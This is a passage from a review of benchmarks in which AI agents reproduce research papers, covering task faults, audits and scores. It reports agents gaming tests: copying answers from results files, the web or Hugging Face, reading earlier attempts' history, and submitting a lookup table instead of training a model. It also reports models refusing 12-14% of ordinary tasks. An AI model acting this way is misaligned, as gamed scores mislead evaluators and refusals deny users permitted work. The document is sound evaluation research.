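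On the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5's better run, which used Claude Code, cost $87 for all the tasks, while its runs that scored 42% cost more than $150 each.

CORE-Agent was once the better choice. Siegel and colleagues built it in 2024 by adding hints about common mistakes and a check on the answer file's format to AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold. With GPT-4o, these changes raised the score on Hard tasks from 7% to 21%. The makers suggest that such detailed instructions may hold back stronger models, or that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code.

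Neither explanation fits the later results well. *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a study led by Nitya Nadgir, introduced a corrected version of the benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1. On it, Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent but only 92.3% with Claude Code. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code's lead shrank from 36 percentage points to eight. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from the faulty tasks, and the benchmark's makers gave no regraded score for the CORE-Agent run that could rule this out. The later study also gave CORE-Agent five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes. On one task, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code ran out of time after computing the right answer.

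GPT-5.4 failed 19 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent, but with Codex CLI it solved 18 of those 19 in at least one configuration. The logs show that in two of the failures, links to the task's files pointed to the wrong place, and in one of these the agent found an empty data folder. Opus 4.6 encountered the same fault in that task and repaired the links. A low score can therefore come from a faulty setup that only some models notice and fix.

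Updating an agent's scaffold can change its score. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with one version of the Codex CLI scaffold than with a later one, in which it ran about a third fewer commands. Developers who publish a score should therefore include the scaffold's version.

### Searching the logs for faults

The December corrections concerned answers that the grader had wrongly rejected. Nadgir and colleagues also examined the answers it had accepted. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches agents' logs for behavior that people have described in advance, and looked for three things:

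- After a failure, whether the agent had in fact done the task and given a defensible answer.
- After a success, whether it had skipped the reproduction or made the wrong calculation.
- In every task, whether the answer was already in a file, or needed only a trivial step such as counting rows.

People then read the logs of every failed task and every task the tool had flagged. They found errors in 15 tasks and another problem, that agents could take shortcuts, in 20. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the original 45 were faulty.

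| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong stored answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the stored answer is the lowest |
| Unclear or mistaken question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset without naming the dataset |
| Grader rejects a right answer | 7 | A text file contains the full accuracy and a figure shows it rounded, but the grader accepts only the rounded number |
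| Impossible task | 4 | The data are no longer online |
| Shortcut | 20 | The agent can count the matching rows in a supplied table without running the paper's analysis |

Some faults were hard to see even for people who had run the code. In one task, the designers' three runs had all given the same answer. Several agents later gave other answers although their logs showed no mistake, so Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found the result varied. In another task, a point on a curve depended on whether the agent used Python 3.6, like the original authors, or Python 3.12 with newer libraries. In a third, the script set its random seed on an early line, so an agent that ran only the relevant part missed that line and got a different number.

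Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of the faulty tasks and edited the other 15 by changing or deleting a question, correcting the stored answer or adjusting the grader. They also added ten new tasks, bringing the total to 39. They accepted it when an agent ran only the code it needed for its answer, because the agent had still computed the result.

Some of the repairs made the grader more lenient than necessary. One question asks for the p-value of a comparison between groups, but the code prints three p-values that fit the description, and the new grader accepts any of them. This is fair to an agent that read the question differently from its author, but it also passes an agent that picked one of the three at random. Rewriting the question to identify a single comparison would have removed the ambiguity without making the grader more lenient.

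### Why weak agents did not expose the faults

Most of these faults were in the benchmark from the start, but agents in 2024 rarely got far enough to encounter them. Those agents often got stuck installing libraries and never produced an answer that the grader could wrongly reject.

Wrongly rejected answers are also hard to notice when most attempts fail anyway. Suppose eight of 45 tasks reject every right answer. An agent that can solve 21% of the tasks would have about 8 × 0.21 ≈ 1.7 right answers rejected, among some 37 failures. An agent that can solve 95% would have 7.6 rejected, among only about ten failures, so someone who reads those failures will find the faults almost immediately.

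The shortcuts went largely unused for the same reason. They were available in 44% of the tasks, but the best agent of 2024 passed only 21%. Even if it had used a shortcut in every task it passed, it would have left at least half of the shortcuts unused.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* concludes that automatic grading works for roughly the first 80% of a benchmark and that people have to check the rest by hand. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if strong models never succeed at a task over many attempts, the task is probably broken. Such tasks still need checking, because some are just hard, like the 19 in DeployBench that every model failed but the designers' own scripts passed.

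### How an answer can leak

Taking a shortcut is not always dishonest. If a task asks only for an accuracy figure and the repository contains a results file, most researchers would open the file. Designers who want the agent to run the experiment have to say so. In a later study, Nadgir and colleagues told agents to obtain the result exclusively by running the paper's code. Clear instructions help, but an agent can still find the answer if the results file is left in the repository.

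#### Result files in the repository

Authors often upload their outputs along with their code. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues found that the agent's main failure in nine of 400 runs was repeating a number from the released files. All nine runs involved papers with code.

Designers can delete old outputs from the repository, but they can't delete files that the code needs, even if those files contain an answer. The table whose rows an agent could count was part of the study's data, and a file can also be the output of one script and the input of the next. An agent can answer some questions without any file. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because plotting software assigns default colors in a fixed order. Designers would have to change the question to fix that task.

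#### Numbers printed in the paper

The agent that found an empty data folder, GPT-5.4 with CORE-Agent, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted one of them. The grader marked the answer wrong because the number came from a different experiment in the same paper, but it would have accepted the right number copied the same way.

AutoExperiment removes the results from the paper, and *SUPER* asks for results that no paper contains. When the agent has to know the target, an audit like RECLAIM's can catch a copied number, as long as the agent has not altered the logs. It can also catch a number the model remembers from training, because no command in the log will have produced it.

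#### Code and answers on the web

Agents with internet access can search for the original code or the benchmark itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* analyzed agent logs from CORE-Bench and three other benchmarks and found that many agents took shortcuts, such as finding a task's reference answer on Hugging Face, where developers share datasets.

Designers usually block sites where an agent could look up the answers. Siegel and colleagues blocked CodeOcean, but a block covers only the addresses that designers think of, and authors often keep a second copy of their code on GitHub. Cutting off the internet completely, as in FrontierCS 2, is more reliable. However, the designers then have to supply every library the agent might need, which removes much of the installation work that CORE-Bench is meant to test. The CORE-Bench leaderboard also encrypts the agents' logs it offers for download, so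 that search engines cannot index the answers in them.

Agents can also find answers left by earlier agents. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage by reading the change history from previous attempts. Starting each attempt on a new machine prevents this, as long as nothing is copied over from the old one.

#### Contamination

A model may have seen the paper's code or results during training. An agent that has to restore a deleted function could then reproduce it from memory. Remembering the code helps little when the agent already has the complete repository, though it may remember how other people fixed a broken installation. When GPT-4o restored single functions in AutoExperiment without seeing the paper, it may have relied partly on memory as well as on the surrounding code.

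Developers can test for contamination by asking a model to recite task details or solutions it should not have seen. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each of that benchmark's bug-fixing tasks. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions, sometimes word for word. A successful recitation is strong evidence that the model saw the material, but a model can also benefit from code it can't quote, so a failure to recite is only weak evidence against contamination.

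Using recent papers protects less against memorization when the models are newer than the papers, as they are in RECLAIM. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore warn that memorized fixes may inflate the scores on papers with released code. They expect the effect to be limited because their machines differ from those used in the original work, so memorized installation steps often fail. Papers without released code carry less risk because they had no official implementation to memorize.

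CORE-Bench also had a private test set, reserved for use once an agent passed 80%. Nobody outside the CORE-Bench team knew which papers were in it, so developers could not adjust a scaffold to its particular tasks. The papers themselves are public, however, so models may have trained on them.

### When faults hide each other

Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them can partly cancel out, leaving a believable average. Of the 45 original CORE-Bench tasks, 11 had only errors, 16 had only shortcuts, four had both and 14 had neither. Imagine the worst case, in which an agent fails all 15 tasks with errors and passes all 16 that have only a shortcut. If it can honestly solve a share *p* of the sound tasks, its score is

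(16 + 14*p*) / 45.

| Share the agent can honestly solve | Score in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 100% | 67% |

The agent at 60% gets nearly the right score, although fewer than a third of the tasks measured anything. Two agents that are 80 points apart appear only 25 points apart. The real distortion was smaller, because agents did not take every shortcut and most of the errors affected only some correct answers.

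The results for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code suggest that shortcuts did not explain its success. It scored 95% after the December corrections, which left the shortcuts in place, and 89.7% on CORE-Bench v1.1, which removed them. It failed two of 44 tasks with the shortcuts and four of 39 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People who check only the failures will find correct answers that were wrongly rejected but no undeserved successes, so each correction will raise the score. This is roughly what happened in December 2025. No one found the 20 shortcuts until Nadgir and colleagues checked the successes too.

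### Replacing a benchmark or keeping it

Once the best agents score close to 100%, designers usually build a harder benchmark, because a test that agents already pass can't show that they have improved. Anthropic recommends keeping such tests mainly to catch new agent versions that do worse at something older ones could do.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that this approach discards useful information, because accuracy is only one of the things a benchmark can measure. They first show that accuracy no longer separates the best agents. By their rule, two scores *s*₁ and *s*₂ are indistinguishable if they differ by no more than

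1.96 × √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)) / *m*),

where *m* is the square root of the number of tasks, or about 6.2 for 39 tasks. This is a very forgiving rule, under which a score of 62% would be indistinguishable from 100%. But their conclusion does not depend on it. With *m* set to the full 39, the cutoff would be about 91%, and the top five agents all scored at least 97.4%.

They then compare the agents in other ways:

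- **Cost:** GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4% with Codex CLI, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.
- **Reliability:** Five agents repeated the benchmark five times each. The more accurate agents also gave more consistent results. On average the agents passed 93% of the time but put their confidence at only 32%, and none was better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.
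- **Transfer to other fields:** Twelve agents attempted 19 tasks from engineering, physics, economics and computer science, and scored between 84% and 100%.

The transfer test shows that high scores on CORE-Bench do not depend on its original mix of fields, but the test is already too easy to distinguish between the best agents. The cost and reliability results are better reasons to keep the old benchmark. Researchers could measure cost and reliability on a harder benchmark, but a corrected one is better for measuring reliability. Every task in CORE-Bench v1.1 has been solved by at least one agent, so an inconsistent result is more likely to come from the agent than from the task. Researchers still need a harder benchmark to find out whether agents can do more than they could a year ago.

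A benchmark that replaces a faulty one can have just as many faults. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified instead of correcting it, citing serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it had audited, as well as contamination. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the older benchmark "Flawed" but still reports results for the 484 of its 500 tasks that work on Epoch AI's machines.

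Nadgir and colleagues had similar trouble with their tasks from other fields. They started with 30, removed 12, edited eight and added six. They then found more errors in another round of agents' logs, so they removed five more tasks and corrected the grading of another, which left 19. Designers who replace a benchmark should therefore expect to search the new one's logs for errors too, and again when stronger agents become available.

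## How well do agents do, and where do they fail?

In 2026, the best agent on one reproduction benchmark solved every task, while the best on another solved about one in seven tasks. Scores are highest when the agent receives code that somebody has already run and lowest when it has to write most of the code itself.

### With code that already works

On the corrected CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 in the CORE-Agent scaffold solved all 39 tasks. The runners-up, which all used Codex CLI with either GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4, each solved 38 (97.4%). On the 19 tasks from other fields, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* covers only agents in Codex CLI. Two of them solved all 19, one with GPT-5.2 and one with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. Both sets are small, so a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 91% on the main set and 83% on the other.

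Social science results are more uneven. Alizadeh and colleagues ran two agents three times each on their 221 tasks.

| Average of three runs | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every answer correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks the agent could not complete | 0% | 17.8% |

There are about four tasks per paper. If each agent's mistakes were spread evenly over the tasks, Claude Code would get every answer right for about 76% of papers, which is close to its actual figure, and Codex would for 14%, which is below its actual figure. Codex's mistakes must therefore have been concentrated in certain papers. This would be expected if a script that fails to run spoils every answer that depends on it. Codex was often stopped by missing R packages and by file paths that existed only on the authors' computers.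 Even on the tasks it completed, about one in four of its answers was wrong.

The 62.1% may understate what Codex can do. The same model in the same scaffold scored 97.4% on the corrected CORE-Bench. Alizadeh and colleagues blocked web searches and access to outside folders, and they report that Codex did not reliably repair broken code under these restrictions, even with extra instructions. In their tests, it scored 76.5% on the original CORE-Bench's social science tasks. Some of the gap between 76.5% and 97.4% probably comes from their setup, and some from faulty tasks that the corrected version fixed.

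Claude Code's high score does not seem to come from having memorized the papers. It answered 93.3% of tasks correctly for papers published before its training cutoff and 96.2% for later ones. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked it to identify the papers from their anonymized files, it gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of them.

### With whatever the authors released

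RECLAIM's scores are much lower. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each of four models once per paper, in a simple scaffold with the same seven tools and no model-specific advice.

| Model | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |

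Claude, GPT and Gemini models were left out because of the cost, so these results do not show what the strongest agents can do. Small differences between models also mean little, because there was only one run per paper.

Missing code lowered reproduction rates more than missing trained weights did. The four models together reproduced 23% of Run papers and 22% of Retrain papers, but only 10% of Reimplement papers. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell at both steps, and its drop from Run to Retrain could easily be due to chance.

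Better models differed from weaker ones more in how often they got at least a partial result than in how often they fully reproduced a paper. On Retrain papers, Muse Spark 1.2 got at least a partial result in 23 of 33 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 22, and MiniMax-M2.7 in nine. Full reproductions ranged only from five to nine.

### Without the authors' code

#### PaperBench

When PaperBench appeared in 2025, its best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the 20 papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, while the best agent scored 27%.

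Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, report newer scores on all 20 papers. Their scaffold, AiScientist, uses a coordinating agent to assign reading, planning, coding and experiments to specialist agents. The specialists keep their plans, logs and diagnoses in shared files, so later agents can see what earlier ones tried. The table compares AiScientist with Codex CLI and with two simpler scaffolds that came with PaperBench.

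| Scaffold | Model | Score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 33.7% | $12.20 |
| AiScientist | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | $15.67 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | $33.05 |
| BasicAgent | GLM-5 | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| IterativeAgent | GLM-5 | 22.4% | $54.90 |

GLM-5 scored 11 points higher when the scaffold was changed. IterativeAgent, which makes a model work longer, cost more than four times as much as AiScientist and scored no better than BasicAgent. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files from AiScientist, its score fell by 6.4 points, so a record of earlier attempts seems to help more than extra time.

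The rise from 21% to 33.7% is an imperfect measure of progress since 2025, because Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of o3-mini and gave each agent 24 hours on a more powerful graphics processor. Scores also vary widely between papers, with GPT-5.5 scoring 57.1% on one and 1.5% on another. Grading alone costs about $832 for the full set, which discourages repeat runs. OpenAI lists a version with only ten papers in its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex.

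#### PaperBenchX: papers from other sciences

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends this format beyond machine learning. Its 93 tasks come from 12 research areas, including antennas, photonics, chemistry and robotics, and many require specialist simulation software. The agent receives the paper, a working installation of the software and a description of the experiment and the required evidence. It has four to 72 hours, depending on the task, to write a program that produces that evidence.

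The researchers then delete the agent's output and run its program again on a clean machine without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol grades the new output against a hidden rubric, and ordinary programs check units and numerical values. The median task has 38 criteria, and a paper counts as fully reproduced if its weighted score is above 90%.

| Model | Scaffold | Average score | Fully reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
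| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 59.1% | 13 of 93 (14.0%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 58.2% | 12 (12.9%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 58.0% | 11 (11.8%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 55.1% | 9 (9.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 52.5% | 7 (7.5%) |

Five other models, all in Claude Code, averaged between 27.5% and 49.2%, and none fully reproduced more than seven papers. The top three are only one paper apart, so their order could easily change in another run. The two Fable models refused 12% to 14% of the tasks, and Opus 5 took over those tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own work as well as the other models'.

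There were 71 papers that no agent fully reproduced. Broken tasks are unlikely to be the reason. For each task, an expert wrote a working solution and reran it on a clean copy of the machine, and two other experts reviewed the task and its scoring. Difficulty varied greatly by field, with the ten agents averaging 84% in computational materials science and 34% on radio-frequency filters.

#### ReproBAIT: rebuilding tools for biology

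*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild machine-learning tools used in biology. The benchmark comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The agent receives the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. It has 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. Its score is the new tool's result as a percentage of the original tool's result on the same measure.

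The three tools are a closed-source program for designing molecules; ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences for a given structure; and RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. RFdiffusion3 is the most complex, and the benchmark covers only one of its functions. All agents used the same simple scaffold, and each figure is the average of three attempts.

| Tool | Agent receives | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
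|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular design tool | Abstract | 101.6% | 100.8% | 100.7% |
| | Full paper | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| ProteinMPNN | Abstract | 101.0% | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| | Full paper | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| RFdiffusion3 | Abstract | 19.6% | 101.1%* | 0% |
| | Full paper | 22.8% | 99.6%* | 0% |

*The agent submitted a table of known structures instead of training a model.

A fourth model, Qwen3.8-2.4T, scored about 100% on the molecular design tool. On ProteinMPNN, it scored 67.9% with the abstract and 76.7% with the full paper. All four models scored five to nine points higher on ProteinMPNN with the full paper, but their scores on the easier molecular design tool were already at the ceiling with the abstract. Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not regard scores above 100% as a sign of a better tool, because the agents were optimizing for a single measure.

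#### Social science without code

Lack of code seems to be less of an obstacle in social science. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) took 48 papers that people had reproduced, hid the results, and had agents write the analysis from scratch to recover them. They describe the strongest agents as quite successful. A typical statistical analysis is probably much shorter than the code for a new machine-learning method, and takes minutes instead of hours to run, so an agent can correct more of its mistakes.

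### Where agents go wrong

Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read the record of each RECLAIM run and assign the run to one of nine categories. Seven of the categories are types of mistake, and the other two describe how a sound attempt ended.

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent followed the method but missed the target | 76 |
| It reproduced the result | 72 |
| It wrote the method itself and never checked it against the paper | 63 |
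| It ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| It measured the wrong released file or model | 38 |
| It failed before producing any number | 31 |
| It could not install the software | 24 |
| It never started an experiment | 13 |
| It repeated a number from the released files | 9 |
| No category assigned | 28 |

The auditor counted 73 successes, but the model that sorted the runs put one of them under "wrong released file or model".

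#### Code that the agent never checked

The most common mistake was writing the method and reporting its result without checking any part of it against the paper. Suppose an agent has to rebuild the invented review classifier, and the paper also gives the accuracy without the weighting rule. The agent could train the version without the rule first. If its accuracy is below the paper's figure, the fault must be in the data or the word splitting, and the agent can fix it before writing the rule. In RECLAIM, agents that successfully rebuilt a method usually ran this kind of check before starting the expensive training.

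Of the 63 runs with unchecked code, 38 were on Reimplement papers. The other 25 were on papers with public code, so the agent could have compared its version with that code or used it instead.

Agents ran the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successful runs (79%) and in 160 of the 299 failed runs that have a category (54%). These figures overstate the link between running the script and success, because Reimplement papers have no such script and most runs on them failed. Without those papers, agents ran the script in 58 of 60 successes (97%) and in between 77% and 89% of failures. The failure figure is a range because it is uncertain which papers the 28 uncategorized runs belong to.

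#### Fixing or rewriting

The same risk appears in CORE-Bench, where every agent has the code. Nadgir and colleagues examined 390 attempts and compared two responses to code that would not run. Agents that found and fixed the cause solved the task in 95.2% of 269 cases, compared with 67.8% of 59 cases for agents that abandoned the original code and wrote their own.

The gap was just as wide on the 26 tasks where some agents fixed the code and others rewrote it, at 96% for fixes against 68% for rewrites, so task difficulty doesn't seem to explain it, even if agents rewrite more often on harder tasks. Some agents may have rewritten the code only after their fixes failed, which could account for part of the gap.

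In one task, agents had to measure how well several kinds of drug data predict which drugs are similar. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code could not install an R package, so it rewrote the analysis with different data preparation and got the wrong answer. The same model in the OpenCode scaffold worked through the version conflicts one at a time, ran the original analysis and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode also succeeded by writing a small substitute for the one part of a missing package that the code needed.

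The scaffold influences which response an agent chooses. Agents made direct fixes 82% of the time in Codex CLI, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues also sorted 56 failures by cause, and the causes differed by scaffold. CORE-Agent had 14 of the 18 failures from calculating the wrong quantity, while OpenCode had all six caused by dependencies. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both scaffolds, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

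#### Mistakes that better models still make

In RECLAIM, failures to install software or produce any number were concentrated in the weaker models. MiniMax-M2.7 had 11 of the 24 installation failures, and Qwen3.6-27B had 19 of the 31 runs that failed before producing a number. The two stronger models also checked their own code more often.

Measuring the wrong released file or model did not become rarer. Muse Spark 1.2, the second-best model overall, made this mistake in 15 runs, more than any other model. The released files sometimes contribute to the mistake. For seven papers, the settings in these files differed from those in the paper.

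PaperBenchX shows a similar weakness in stronger agents. Wu and colleagues divide their criteria into building the model, running it, and showing that the output supports the paper's claim. The ten agents averaged 63% and 62% on the first two, but 43% on the third. Agents scored at least 80% on both building and running in 304 attempts, but only 53 of those attempts (17%) were full reproductions. On a task about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for running the simulation but 41.9% for the evidence it produced.

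#### Stopping early

RECLAIM's agents used only 1,888 of their 10,208 H100-hours, or 18%. They didn't need all of it, since every paper has a budget of at least eight hours and some experiments take minutes. But failed runs used only 29% of their budget on average, so the agents usually stopped with time left to check their code or repeat a run. Agents also stopped early in most of DeployBench's failures.

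Salunkhe and colleagues cite similar behavior in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs and can compare their version with the original at any time. In MirrorCode, 97.4% of runs ended before the agent had used half its budget. But tight limits can still cause failures. NatureBench allows four hours per task, and the researchers attributed 24.4% of failed runs to a lack of time or budget.

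Making agents work longer would not be enough. In PaperBenchX, the number of steps an agent took had almost no relationship with its score. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 113 steps and GPT-6 Astra 349, yet they scored nearly the same, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 373 and scored 45.5%. How an agent uses its remaining time matters more, and RECLAIM's successful runs suggest that it helps to compare intermediate results with the paper.

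### Do agents save people time?

An agent that sometimes fails can still be useful to a researcher who supervises it. Nadgir and colleagues tested this in a small randomized study. Five people attempted to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person did five papers alone and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, making 50 sessions of up to three hours each. People working alone could search the web but not use generative AI.

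Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the time limit and none of the sessions with it did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after the person had started it. In the other six, the person had to clarify the task, suggest a different approach or correct a serious mistake.

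People found the agent most useful for installing software and running code. The agent at least partly overcame 112 of the 114 obstacles logged in sessions it completed by itself. People working alone on the same papers left 11 of 60 obstacles unresolved.

All five participants co-wrote the study, had master's degrees in data science and knew when they were using the agent. Five people are also too few to show whether others would save as much time. More seriously, nobody had established the correct result for each paper beforehand, so the study shows that people finished sooner with an agent, but not that their answers were equally reliable.

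### Why scores from the same year differ so much

Both the near-perfect and the very low scores can be accurate, because the benchmarks require different amounts of work and define success differently.

| Benchmark | Does the agent write the method? | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | No | Tasks with every answer right | 100% |
| SocSci-Repro-Bench | No | Individual answers | 93.4% |
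| RECLAIM, Run papers | No | Papers whose main result the agent obtained | 41% |
| PaperBench | Yes | Weighted share of about 400 criteria per paper | 33.7% |
| PaperBenchX | Yes | Papers with more than 90% on the rubric | 14.0% |
| ReproBAIT, ProteinMPNN | Yes | Performance on one measure, relative to the original | 109.5% |

An agent that starts from working code avoids most of the decisions it could get wrong. FrontierCS 2, where the agent writes one part of a working system, falls between the extremes, with a best score of 58%. RECLAIM's Run papers also come with code, but nobody had confirmed beforehand that their results could be reproduced. People had confirmed this for ReproBridge, where Claude Opus 5 reproduced 89.2% of the results from the original repositories.

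PaperBenchX gives a rough idea of how much RECLAIM's scores might improve with stronger models. On PaperBenchX, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer version of RECLAIM's best model, fully reproduced seven papers, and GPT-6 Astra reproduced 13. If the same ratio applied to RECLAIM, GPT-6 Astra would reproduce 27% × 13/7 ≈ 50% of its papers. This is only a guess, because the counts are small and the two benchmarks cover different fields, but it suggests that stronger models would reproduce more of RECLAIM's papers, though not all of them.

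The definition of success matters most when a task has many parts. If a PaperBenchX task has 38 equally weighted criteria, an agent can miss at most three and still score above 90%. If the agent meets each criterion independently with the same probability, its chance of a full reproduction rises steeply as that probability increases.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of a full reproduction |
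|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 95% | 88% |

Real criteria have different weights and depend on one another, so the actual rise would be less steep. Even so, an agent can do most of the work correctly and still almost never reproduce a whole paper, and a modest improvement in each step could greatly increase how often it does.
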